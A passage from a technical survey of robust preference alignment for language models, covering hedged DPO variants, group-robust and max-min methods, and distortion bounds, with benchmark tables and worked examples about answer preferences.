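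But DPO-PRO is conservative in a different way, because each pair has its own budget and the adversary can shift every preference in the dataset against the model at once. This resembles Soyster's method, which assumed that every item on the truck would be as heavy as possible. A real change in taste is more selective. If users come to want shorter answers, the model's preferences become less popular on some pairs and more popular on others. The shared budget in Robust Nash Alignment avoids some of this pessimism, but only among responses to the same prompt, and it makes the computation much harder.

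The claim that uncertainty shrinks with more data holds for sampling error but not for distribution shift. A million more prompts from experienced cooks give a better estimate of what experienced cooks ask, but do little to predict what the teenagers who use the product next year will ask. A label-only hedge doesn't directly protect against new kinds of prompts, a new mix of users, or unfamiliar responses from the tuned model. It may not help much even when tastes change. When Jian and Yang switched the scoring rule from fear to anger, the label hedge improved the Qwen model's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

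DPO-PRO also protects least where the labels look most certain. At ρ = 0.04, it allows a 99% preference to fall only to 97%, and a unanimous one not at all. That is reasonable if unanimity means the answer is obvious. But when $q$ comes from asking one AI judge the same question ten times, ten identical answers may only reflect the judge's consistent bias, for instance towards longer responses.

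## Hedging against shifts in the whole preference dataset

A hedge on the whole dataset also lets the adversary alter the prompts and responses, or change how often each comparison occurs.

### Wasserstein DPO

Xu and colleagues define a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of whole comparisons. Nobody can search such a ball directly for a large language model, so they use a penalty instead.

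Suppose the adversary may move comparison $i$ by a small distance $d_i$, as long as the root-mean-square distance over all $n$ comparisons is at most ρ. The move raises the loss on that comparison by about $g_i d_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss in its steepest direction. The adversary does the most damage by moving each comparison in proportion to its slope, which gives

$$\text{Wasserstein DPO loss} \approx \text{average DPO loss} + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

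With two comparisons whose slopes are 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves the second three times as far as the first, and the penalty is 0.22. The theorem behind this approximation requires a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the dataset grows, so it gives little support for using the approximation with a large fixed radius.

For changes to the text, the slope equals $\sigma(-m)$ times the rate at which the margin changes with the text. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by making the margin less sensitive to wording, which is the purpose of the hedge, or by making the margin so large that the loss curve is nearly flat. Unlike the hedges on labels, this penalty does not limit large margins.

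### KL DPO

KL DPO, also from Xu and colleagues, reweights the comparisons without changing them. At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss $\ell_i$ of every comparison, weights each one in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, and updates the model on the weighted average loss. The temperature $\tau$ replaces the radius, and a lower $\tau$ means a stronger hedge.

Take three comparisons. The model fits the first well, is undecided about the second and leans the wrong way on the third:

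| Probability the model gives to the recorded verdict | Loss | Weight in plain DPO | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Weight, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.2 | 33% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 33% | 25% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 33% | 60% | 82% | 99.99% |

KL DPO's heavy weight on the third comparison is appropriate if that comparison records the taste of a neglected minority, but if it is a misclick, the model learns mostly from a mistake. Dr. DPO uses weights proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, the same formula with the sign reversed, so it gives badly fitted comparisons less weight, while KL DPO gives them more.

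Xu and colleagues used low temperatures in their experiments, 0.05 and 0.1 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.005 or 0.01 for larger ones. At the start of training, all losses are 0.69 and all weights are equal. But once two losses differ by 0.05, a temperature of 0.005 gives the larger loss about 22,000 times the weight of the other. If the code follows the formula, the larger models soon learned from little more than the worst-fitted comparison in each batch.

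### How much data a hedged model needs

Xu and colleagues also bound how far the trained parameters are from those that unlimited data would give. The distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO on $n$ comparisons, but their bound for both hedged versions shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error takes 4 times as many comparisons at the first rate and 16 times as many at the second. The bound for KL DPO also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. The proofs assume a simplified policy, in which each response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and data that cover those features well under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

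Hedged training may not need that much more data. The proof first shows that the average loss is accurate to within about $n^{-1/2}$, then uses the curvature of the loss to show that the *squared* distance between the parameters is at most of that order. The distance itself is therefore at most of order $n^{-1/4}$. For plain DPO, Xu and colleagues got a better rate by analyzing the gradient directly, but the gradient of a worst-case loss is harder to handle. They leave open whether a better analysis would remove the gap.

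Their bound for Wasserstein DPO may be loose at small radii. It doesn't depend on the radius, and at a radius of zero the method is plain DPO, for which they have already proved the faster rate. So the bound is loose at zero, and it would be odd if the rate suddenly got worse at a tiny positive radius. If the slow rate does hold at useful radii, it would add to the estimation price, the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

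### A sweep of the radius

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* measures this tradeoff in the most detail. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with total variation radii from 0 to 1 on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets.

The algorithm finds the worst case separately within each batch. In a batch of 16, each comparison starts with 6.25% of the weight. A radius of 0.2 gives 26% of the weight to the worst-fitted comparison and none to the three best-fitted ones. A radius of 0.4 gives 46% to the worst-fitted comparison and none to the six best-fitted ones, and a radius of 1.0 gives all the weight to the worst-fitted comparison.

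The next table gives RewardBench scores, averaged over five training runs, for reward models built on Gemma-2B. Random guessing would score about 50%. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Radius | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unhedged) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
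| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.3 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 ± 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 56.5 | 47.4 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The average score rises slightly, but the score on Chat-Hard, which includes pairs written to mislead a judge, already falls by 0.7 points at a radius of 0.1 and by 2.5 points at 0.2. The first drop could be noise, but the second is more than three standard errors. Gains on Reasoning offset this loss, and most of them seem to come from one set of mathematics problems. In a detailed run, accuracy on this set rose from 47.7% to 61.7% at a radius of 0.2, while the scores on the six sets of coding problems moved by less than five points each. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why a hedge should help with reasoning.

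With Mistral-7B as the base model, no radius improved the average in the single reported run. The average was 79.3% unhedged, 77.6% at a radius of 0.1, 78.8% at 0.2 and 69.1% at 0.4. Chi-squared hedges on Gemma showed a similar pattern, with 73.0% unhedged, 74.5% at a radius of 0.2 and 56.5% at 0.4.

Large radii also make training unreliable. A standard error of 8.7 over five runs means individual runs typically differ from their mean by about 19 points. In another table, Mandal and colleagues list a single Gemma run for each radius, and the model with a radius of 1.0 scored 73.4%, above its unhedged baseline of 71.7%. So a developer who tries a large radius only once could conclude that it's harmless or that it severely hurts performance.

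Unlike RewardBench, new comparisons from Unified-Feedback come from the training distribution, so accuracy on them gives the price of robustness directly. Mandal and colleagues measured it for three versions of the training set, with one run each:

| Radius | Full training set | Without Anthropic's dialogue data | Without Chatbot Arena data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unhedged) | 76.5 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
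| 0.1 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| 0.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| 0.6 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 71.0 |
| 0.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| 1.0 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 71.4 |

At a radius of 0.2 or less, the effect of hedging ranges from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 0.5. At a radius of 1.0, hedging lowers the score by 1.1 to 4.7 points. Differences of about a point mean little here, because Mandal and colleagues trained an unhedged model twice on the data without Anthropic's dialogues and got 74.3% and 75.5%.

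The last column is the most worrying. At a radius of 0.6, accuracy on familiar data fell by 5 points, but the RewardBench average for the same setup fell from 72.5% to 51.8%. On the coding problems the hedged model scored only 21% to 26%, so it usually preferred the wrong code. A hedge against shift is supposed to give up some quality on familiar data for better results on unfamiliar data, but this one lost quality on both, and about four times as much on the unfamiliar data. The hedge could only reweight recorded comparisons, and putting heavy weight on the worst-fitted pairs probably amplified labeling mistakes.

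### From reward models to policies

Mandal and colleagues then trained policies in two ways. They combined hedged reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same radius at both stages. They also trained hedged DPO models directly on the 400,000 comparisons. A policy's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability.

The radius had little effect on the PPO results. On Unified-Feedback, the unhedged Gemma policy scored 59.8% and the hedged ones scored between 59.6% and 60.3%. The best single result on RewardBench was 52.3% at a radius of 0.1, against 48.7% without a hedge. Even the reward models with a radius of 1.0 did not visibly harm the policies. PPO training used only 5,000 prompts and took about ten minutes, so the policies had probably not moved far from the reference model.

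Hedged DPO improved at most of the radii, including on new comparisons from the training distribution. In the table, HHH (a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers) and MT Bench (a set of chat questions) both come from outside the training data.

| Radius | Gemma, familiar data | Gemma, HHH | Gemma, MT Bench | Mistral, familiar data | Mistral, HHH | Mistral, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
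| 0 (unhedged) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

By these figures, the price is −3.6 points for Gemma at a radius of 1.0. A truly negative price can only come from estimation, and the unhedged Gemma policy had plenty of room to improve. It ranked 60.9% of the familiar pairs correctly, while a reward model built on the same base reached 76.5%. Putting more weight on badly fitted pairs may have helped an undertrained policy learn faster.

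The scoring may also matter, because DPO trains the *change* in log-probability relative to the reference model, while the score compares the final probabilities. A policy can therefore have a positive margin on a pair and still rank the two responses wrongly if the reference model strongly favoured the rejected one.

### TPO's three radii

A single Wasserstein radius lets the adversary spend the same budget on rewording prompts or on flipping labels, whichever does more harm. A developer who expects new wording but stable tastes has no way to express that. TPO, from Jian and Yang, splits the hedge into three parts with a radius for each. Leaving out constants, the training problem is

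$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\omega}\;\sum_g \omega_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\;\max_{\|\delta\|^2\le 2\rho_X}\Big[\ell_{\rho_S}(h_i+\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big].$$

The group radius $\rho_\omega$ limits how far, in total variation, the group weights ω may move from the groups' shares of the training data. The prompt radius $\rho_X$ limits the change δ that the adversary may make to a prompt's embedding $h_i$, and γ is a fixed penalty for making it. The label radius $\rho_S$ sets the penalty on large margins inside the loss $\ell_{\rho_S}$. Setting any radius to zero switches off the corresponding part.

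At each training step, the algorithm first makes a few small changes to every prompt embedding in the batch to raise the loss, much as adversarial training changes the pixels of an image. It then gives more weight to the groups with higher loss and updates the model on the altered prompts, using the new group weights.

Jian and Yang compared the methods on their benchmark of emotional texts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in percent of pairs ranked correctly:

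| Shift | Average: DPO | Average: Wasserstein DPO | Average: TPO | Worst group: DPO | Worst group: Wasserstein DPO | Worst group: TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 77.8 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| Group | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 76.2 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| Prompt | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Preference | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| All three | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 |

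Without a shift, Wasserstein DPO loses 2.0 points of average accuracy and gains 6.3 points for the worst-served group. Many developers would accept that trade-off. TPO achieves a slightly larger gain for the worst-served group with no measurable loss of average accuracy, although its search over settings favoured that outcome.

This trade-off did not appear on LLaMA-3.2-1B. Wasserstein DPO lowered average accuracy in all five conditions, by up to 1.6 points, and lowered the worst group's accuracy in every condition except the prompt shift, where it rose by 0.4 points. Hedging probably had less to improve because plain DPO already served all groups fairly evenly. Its worst group was 2.6 points below the average, compared with 9.1 points on Qwen.

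The radius designed for a particular shift doesn't always protect best against it. On Qwen, the prompt hedge alone raised the worst group's accuracy under the preference shift from 78.2% to 83.0%, while the label hedge, designed for that shift, reached only 80.0%. The prompt hedge also beat the group hedge under the group shift, with worst-group accuracy of 80.4% versus 76.8%. Altering the embeddings seems to help generally, as regularizers that reduce overfitting often do.

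### DoRA and DRTO

*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called DoRA to keep mislabeled or odd examples from dominating a KL hedge. DoRA trains a small classifier to recognize human-preferred responses and multiplies each example's loss by the classifier's score before applying the exponential weights. An example with a high loss then gets a high weight only if its responses resemble the ones people chose.

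Their experiments show how much the performance drop from a plain KL hedge depends on the training loss. They tested the hedge with DPO and two other methods, RRHF and LIRE, which also learn from ranked lists of four responses. The table gives the percentage of 400 test prompts on which GPT-4o preferred a Mistral-7B model's answer to the dataset's own.

| Method | Dialogue: unhedged | Dialogue: KL hedge | Dialogue: DoRA | Summaries: unhedged | Summaries: KL hedge | Summaries: DoRA |
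|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 81.0 |

The plain hedge made no clear difference to DPO, but it lowered RRHF by 17 points on summaries and LIRE by 8 and 12.5 points. All these runs used a multiplier of λ = 1. Because the multiplier is in units of loss, a value of 1 gives a mild hedge when losses differ by a few tenths and a severe one when they differ by several units. This may explain why the methods responded differently, and it means that a value that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

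DoRA recovers nearly all of these losses and often improves on the unhedged model. But with DPO on UltraFeedback, it lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suspect the classifier is the cause, because the preferred responses in that dataset come from several sources. They also acknowledge that guarding against the worst case may bring little benefit when the data are clean.

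*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the hedge to parts of a response. Its method, DRTO, builds on RTO, a version of PPO that rewards individual tokens. DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans, at points where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, and gives more weight to spans with a high loss. The radii are small, 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-squared. When the model was trained and tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, its accuracy was 80.2% without a hedge, 80.1% with the KL version and 79.8% with the chi-squared version. The hedge therefore lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and training took about 17% longer.

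When Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model on a broader set of mathematics problems, the chi-squared version gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on competition problems, 1.0 on graduate science questions and 0.8 on GSM8K in Spanish. The largest gain was on the test closest to the training data, which is not what one would expect from protection against shift. On the MBPP programming tasks, a Qwen model improved from 60.6% to 69.0% with the chi-squared hedge, but plain supervised training on the same data reached 69.4%. Each result comes from one training run, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their unhedged baseline was not uniformly strong on code.

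### Free robustness or a weak baseline?

The same doubt applies to the largest claimed gains. Xu and colleagues trained Llama models on preferences from ArmoRM, a public reward model, and tested them on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% in mathematics with plain DPO and 22% or 24% with KL DPO, depending on the temperature. Its instruction-following score rose from 62% to 72% or 75%, but its score on MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories, fell from 44% to 34% or 36%.

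A mathematics score of 3% is suspiciously low. Their plain DPO model with 1 billion parameters scored 8%. Jian and Yang started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, also used labels from ArmoRM, and got 19.5% with plain DPO. The two training pipelines differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Averaging the six benchmarks still gives a striking picture:

| Model size | Plain DPO, Xu and colleagues | Best hedged model, Xu and colleagues | Plain DPO, Jian and Yang |
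|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.3 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| 3 billion | 33.0 | 38.7 | 37.5 |
| 8 billion | 36.8 | 42.0 | 41.8 |

At the smallest size the two baselines agree, and the hedge adds one point. At the larger sizes the hedge adds more than five points to a weak baseline, which brings it roughly level with Jian and Yang's unhedged model. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come from repairing something that went wrong in plain DPO training. The drop on MuSR is equally hard to interpret, because the 44% was unusually high compared with the 38% that Jian and Yang's plain DPO model scored.

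Overfitting is one possible explanation for the hedged models' advantage. A hedge that slows the growth of DPO's margins acts as a regularizer, whether or not preferences ever shift. Xu and colleagues tested this on the smallest model by stopping plain DPO after two, four and six passes through the data. The average score fell from 28.3 to 27.2 with more training. Three of the four hedged models beat the best of these results, and the fourth matched it. For the larger models, they trained the hedged and unhedged versions for the same time but reported only one stopping point. A model that collapses on mathematics might need a shorter run, a lower learning rate or a higher β instead of a worst-case objective.

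Another of their experiments suggests that hedging acts as regularization. They trained models on pairs of quality measures, such as correctness and helpfulness, and scored them on five measures, some of which were not used in training. The hedged models beat plain DPO on all five, including correctness and helpfulness when those were the training targets. Better scores on the training targets are a sign of better fitting, since robustness to new preferences shouldn't be needed there.

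In a fair comparison, developers would tune the unhedged model's learning rate, β and number of passes with as many trials as they use for the hedged model, choose both models on the same validation data, and repeat the training several times. They would also include a regularizer with no adversary, such as random changes to the prompt embeddings of the same size as the adversarial ones. They would then test all the models on new data from the nominal distribution and on shifts of increasing size. If the hedge protects against shift, its lead should grow as the shift does. If it only regularizes, tuning the baseline should shrink or eliminate its lead, and any lead that remains should not grow with the shift.

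The existing evidence on that last question is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' test with GPT-2, plain DPO got much worse as the scoring rule moved from fear towards anger, while both hedged models stayed steady, as a hedge should. On Jian and Yang's benchmark, TPO's lead over plain DPO in average accuracy on Qwen grew from 0.1 points without a shift to between 2.3 and 2.8 points with one. But its lead for the worst-served group was largest without any shift, at 7.3 points, and fell to 3.5 points when all three shifts occurred together.

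## Hedging across groups of users

A hedge on the whole dataset protects groups of users only indirectly, by giving more weight to whichever comparisons the model fits badly. A developer who knows which group each comparison came from can restrict the adversary to changing the mix of groups, leaving the data within each group fixed. A single misclick then can't get extra weight on its own.

Suppose again that 80% of users want the short egg answer, A, and 20% want the long one, B. The model can now also give a compromise, C, which adds two sentences on egg size to the short answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups value the answers as follows:

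| Policy | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| C with probability 10/11, B with 1/11 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Averaging picks A, while the max-min policy makes the worse-off group as well off as possible. If it gives C with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the majority gets $0.7p$ and the minority gets $1-0.4p$. These are equal at $p = 10/11$, where both groups get about 0.64. The price of robustness is about 0.16, and all of it is conflict price because the utilities are known exactly.

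Most of the protection comes from switching from A to C, which lowers the average by 0.12 and raises the minority from 0 to 0.60. Mixing in a little B lowers the average by another 0.04 and raises the worse-off group by only 0.04.

A developer can also hedge against only a limited rise in the minority's share above 20%. If the limit is below 13 points, A is still the best choice, so the hedge changes nothing. Between 13 and 44 points, the best policy is to always choose C, and above 44 points it is the max-min mixture. The price of robustness therefore rises in steps, because the best policy changes only at 13 and 44 points. TPO's group radius sets a limit of this kind.

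### More weight for the worst-served group

Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\text{loss}(\theta)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples from group $g$. This covers every possible mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them.

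Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train such models by keeping a weight $q_g$ for each group. Leaving aside how the algorithm samples examples, each step does two things:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\,\ell_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta \ell_g.$$

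Here $\ell_g$ is the current loss of group $g$, and $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.3 and 0.7, then with $\eta = 0.1$ the second group has 55 times the weight of the first after 100 steps. Normally the second group's loss falls long before that, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on tasks where a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a rare group. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the rare group has negation words in sentences that do agree. The table compares ordinary training, reweighting (which samples all groups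 equally often) and group DRO:

| Dataset | Average: ordinary | Average: reweighted | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: reweighted | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. The gains in worst-group accuracy depended on strong regularization. With standard settings, the networks fit every training example almost perfectly, so there was almost no loss in any group for group DRO to reweight. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was then 41.1% with or without group DRO.

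Another reason robustness reduces performance only slightly is that, in these tasks, one classifier can serve every group. For example, a waterbird pictured on land is still a waterbird. When users want different answers to the same prompt, there may be no single model that serves them all.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to preference data. The paper calls its method GRPO, but that acronym now usually means group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm, so Group Robust PO is the clearer name. The method minimizes the largest DPO loss of any group. The weight update is the same as before, except that it multiplies the loss by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group, to compensate for small groups coming up less often in training.

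Unlike group DRO, Group Robust PO adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can give each group a different answer. The groups then compete only for the shared network's capacity, and the two-group conflict above need not arise.

The main experiment used Gemma-2B and survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The most popular answer in a country counted as preferred, and a random other answer as rejected. Ramesh and colleagues used IPO, a variant of DPO whose squared loss pulls every margin towards one half. Over five runs, the hedged model had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst-served country than plain IPO did. The published charts show individual countries and the worst-served one but no overall average, so readers can't tell from them whether hedging lowered average performance, or by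 how much. Ramesh and colleagues warn that such methods often lower the average, and they offer a setting that blends the average and worst-case objectives.

The two countries that needed extra weight were the ones the model already handled badly before preference training. If the numbering in the charts follows the order above, they were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the worst-served group is not necessarily the smallest.

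### Finding the groups

Many datasets don't record groups at all. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer them from the choices that each labeler makes. Their algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each labeler to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains every model on its own labelers, and repeats. It then trains one policy on

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

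where $r_g$ is the reward model of group $g$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long-winded reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences hardly conflict, so the test provides little evidence of what is lost through max-min training when preferences do conflict.

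The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. When the two groups were equally common, a single reward model agreed with 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, it agreed with 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained policy beat the original model on 50 prompts, for three pairs of contrasting preferences. The averages here give both groups equal weight:

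| Preference pair | Average: single reward, 1:1 | Average: single reward, 10:1 | Average: MaxMin | Worst group: single reward, 1:1 | Worst group: single reward, 10:1 | Worst group: MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 | 57.5 |
| P2 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 46.0 | 54.5 |
| P3 | 54.2 | 50.5 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 45.0 | 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 columns. In that comparison, the worst group gains 0.8 to 5.5 points, and the price of robustness is negative, between −1.4 and −4.8 points. With 50 prompts, one response changes the score by two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

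*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF's responses get worse for the minority as its share of the data shrinks, presumably because the minority's reward model has less to learn from. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share a representation.

Inferring groups also requires several choices from each labeler, linked by an identifier. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pairwise choices alone may not be enough to separate unobserved groups, and that richer feedback, such as a third option, may be necessary.

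### What pooled comparisons leave out

All these prices use an unhedged model as the baseline, which may not be the best model on average. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. But if people nearly always notice which answer they prefer, A wins the vote, because votes don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

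In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this problem as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user chooses A over B with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u_A-u_B)\big)$, so a higher κ means more consistent choices. (They write β for κ, but it is not the KL penalty.) At κ = 20, A wins 53% of the votes in the example, and a method that always picks A has a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or 1.9.

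With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

however many users take part. This is 1.08 at κ = 1, 1.31 at κ = 2 and 2.53 at κ = 5. The limit arises because σ is curved. Strong preferences change the votes less than proportionally, so a small group that cares a lot can cancel out against a large group that hardly cares, and the totals then look the same as if everyone were indifferent.

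The bounds for particular methods, with many comparisons and a large κ, are:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about κ/2 | at least about κ/2 |
| Nash learning (NLHF) | about κ/2 | about κ/2 |
| Reward model plus reinforcement learning, or DPO | at least about κ, at most of order κ² | can grow exponentially with κ |

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that no other permitted policy beats in the pooled vote. Robust Nash Alignment adds a hedge to this method. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) confirms that the robust method's optimal guarantee also holds when the usual KL penalty replaces a fixed limit.

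The exponential result depends on an unusual mismatch between the responses being compared and those the reference model writes. In the construction of Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model learns to rank everything against that response and scores the two that matter incorrectly. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the compared responses come from the reference model itself, a reward-based method with clipped rewards has a distortion of order κ, the same order as the best possible. With a mismatch, distortion grows roughly in proportion to κ times the largest log-ratio between the two distributions. The risk is therefore greater for developers who reuse public datasets written by other models than for those who collect comparisons on their own model's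 responses.

A poor baseline can make the price of robustness look higher or lower than it is. In the 60–40 example, a hedged model that always gives B wins only 47% of votes against A, so it appears worse by win rate, yet its average utility is almost twice as high. The max-min policy gives both groups a utility of 0.55. Compared with A's average of 0.36, this makes hedging appear to have no price, but it is 0.15 below the true best average of 0.70. The 80–20 example avoids these distortions because A wins the pooled vote against both B and C and also has the highest average utility.

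*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes, similarly to Gölz and colleagues, that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward, so developers need some other evidence of how much people care. *MixDPO* (2026) tries to recover some of this information by treating preference strength as a variable whose distribution is learned. It reports that this preserves subgroup preferences better while keeping overall results competitive.

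### Should the worst-served group decide?

The main argument for max-min is that the losses from averaging usually fall on the same people. A user with unusual tastes in recipes may also have unusual tastes in tone and length, so the losses add up instead of evening out. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a controlled study, traces the poor service of minorities to the averaging step in reward learning, and argues that fixes applied after release do not address this cause. Max-min also does not depend on the groups' shares of the training data, which may reflect little more than who signed up to label.

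The max-min policy's independence from group sizes is also its biggest weakness. If the minority in the 80–20 example shrinks to 1% of users, the policy stays the same. The price of robustness rises to 0.35, and 99% of users lose 0.36 each so that the other 1% can gain 0.64 each. Few people would defend that tradeoff for recipes, though they might if the 1% faced serious harm.

Developers can limit this by restricting how much weight the adversary may move, or by setting a floor. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method by Latham and Moharrami that maximizes average welfare subject to a floor for each protected group, which someone has to choose. With a floor of 0.3 in the 80–20 example, the best policy gives A and C equally often. The average welfare is then 0.74, so the price is 0.06 instead of 0.16.

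The max-min objective can also focus on a group whose loss is high only because its preferences are noisy. Suppose one group splits evenly on every comparison, so its DPO loss cannot fall below 0.69, while a second group has a loss of 0.4 that training could reduce to 0.1. The objective gives all its weight to the first group, even though only the second would benefit. Brodkey and colleagues raise this problem with Group Robust PO, noting that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best result. Comparing each group with its own best achievable result removes the problem, but the developer has to estimate that result, which is hard for small groups.

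Reward models have a similar problem because only the differences between their scores matter. Raising all of one group's scores by the same amount leaves its preferences unchanged but can change which group has the lowest reward. MaxMin-RLHF therefore needs a common zero point, such as the reference model's average score for each group. Even then, a group whose scores vary widely may count for more than it should.

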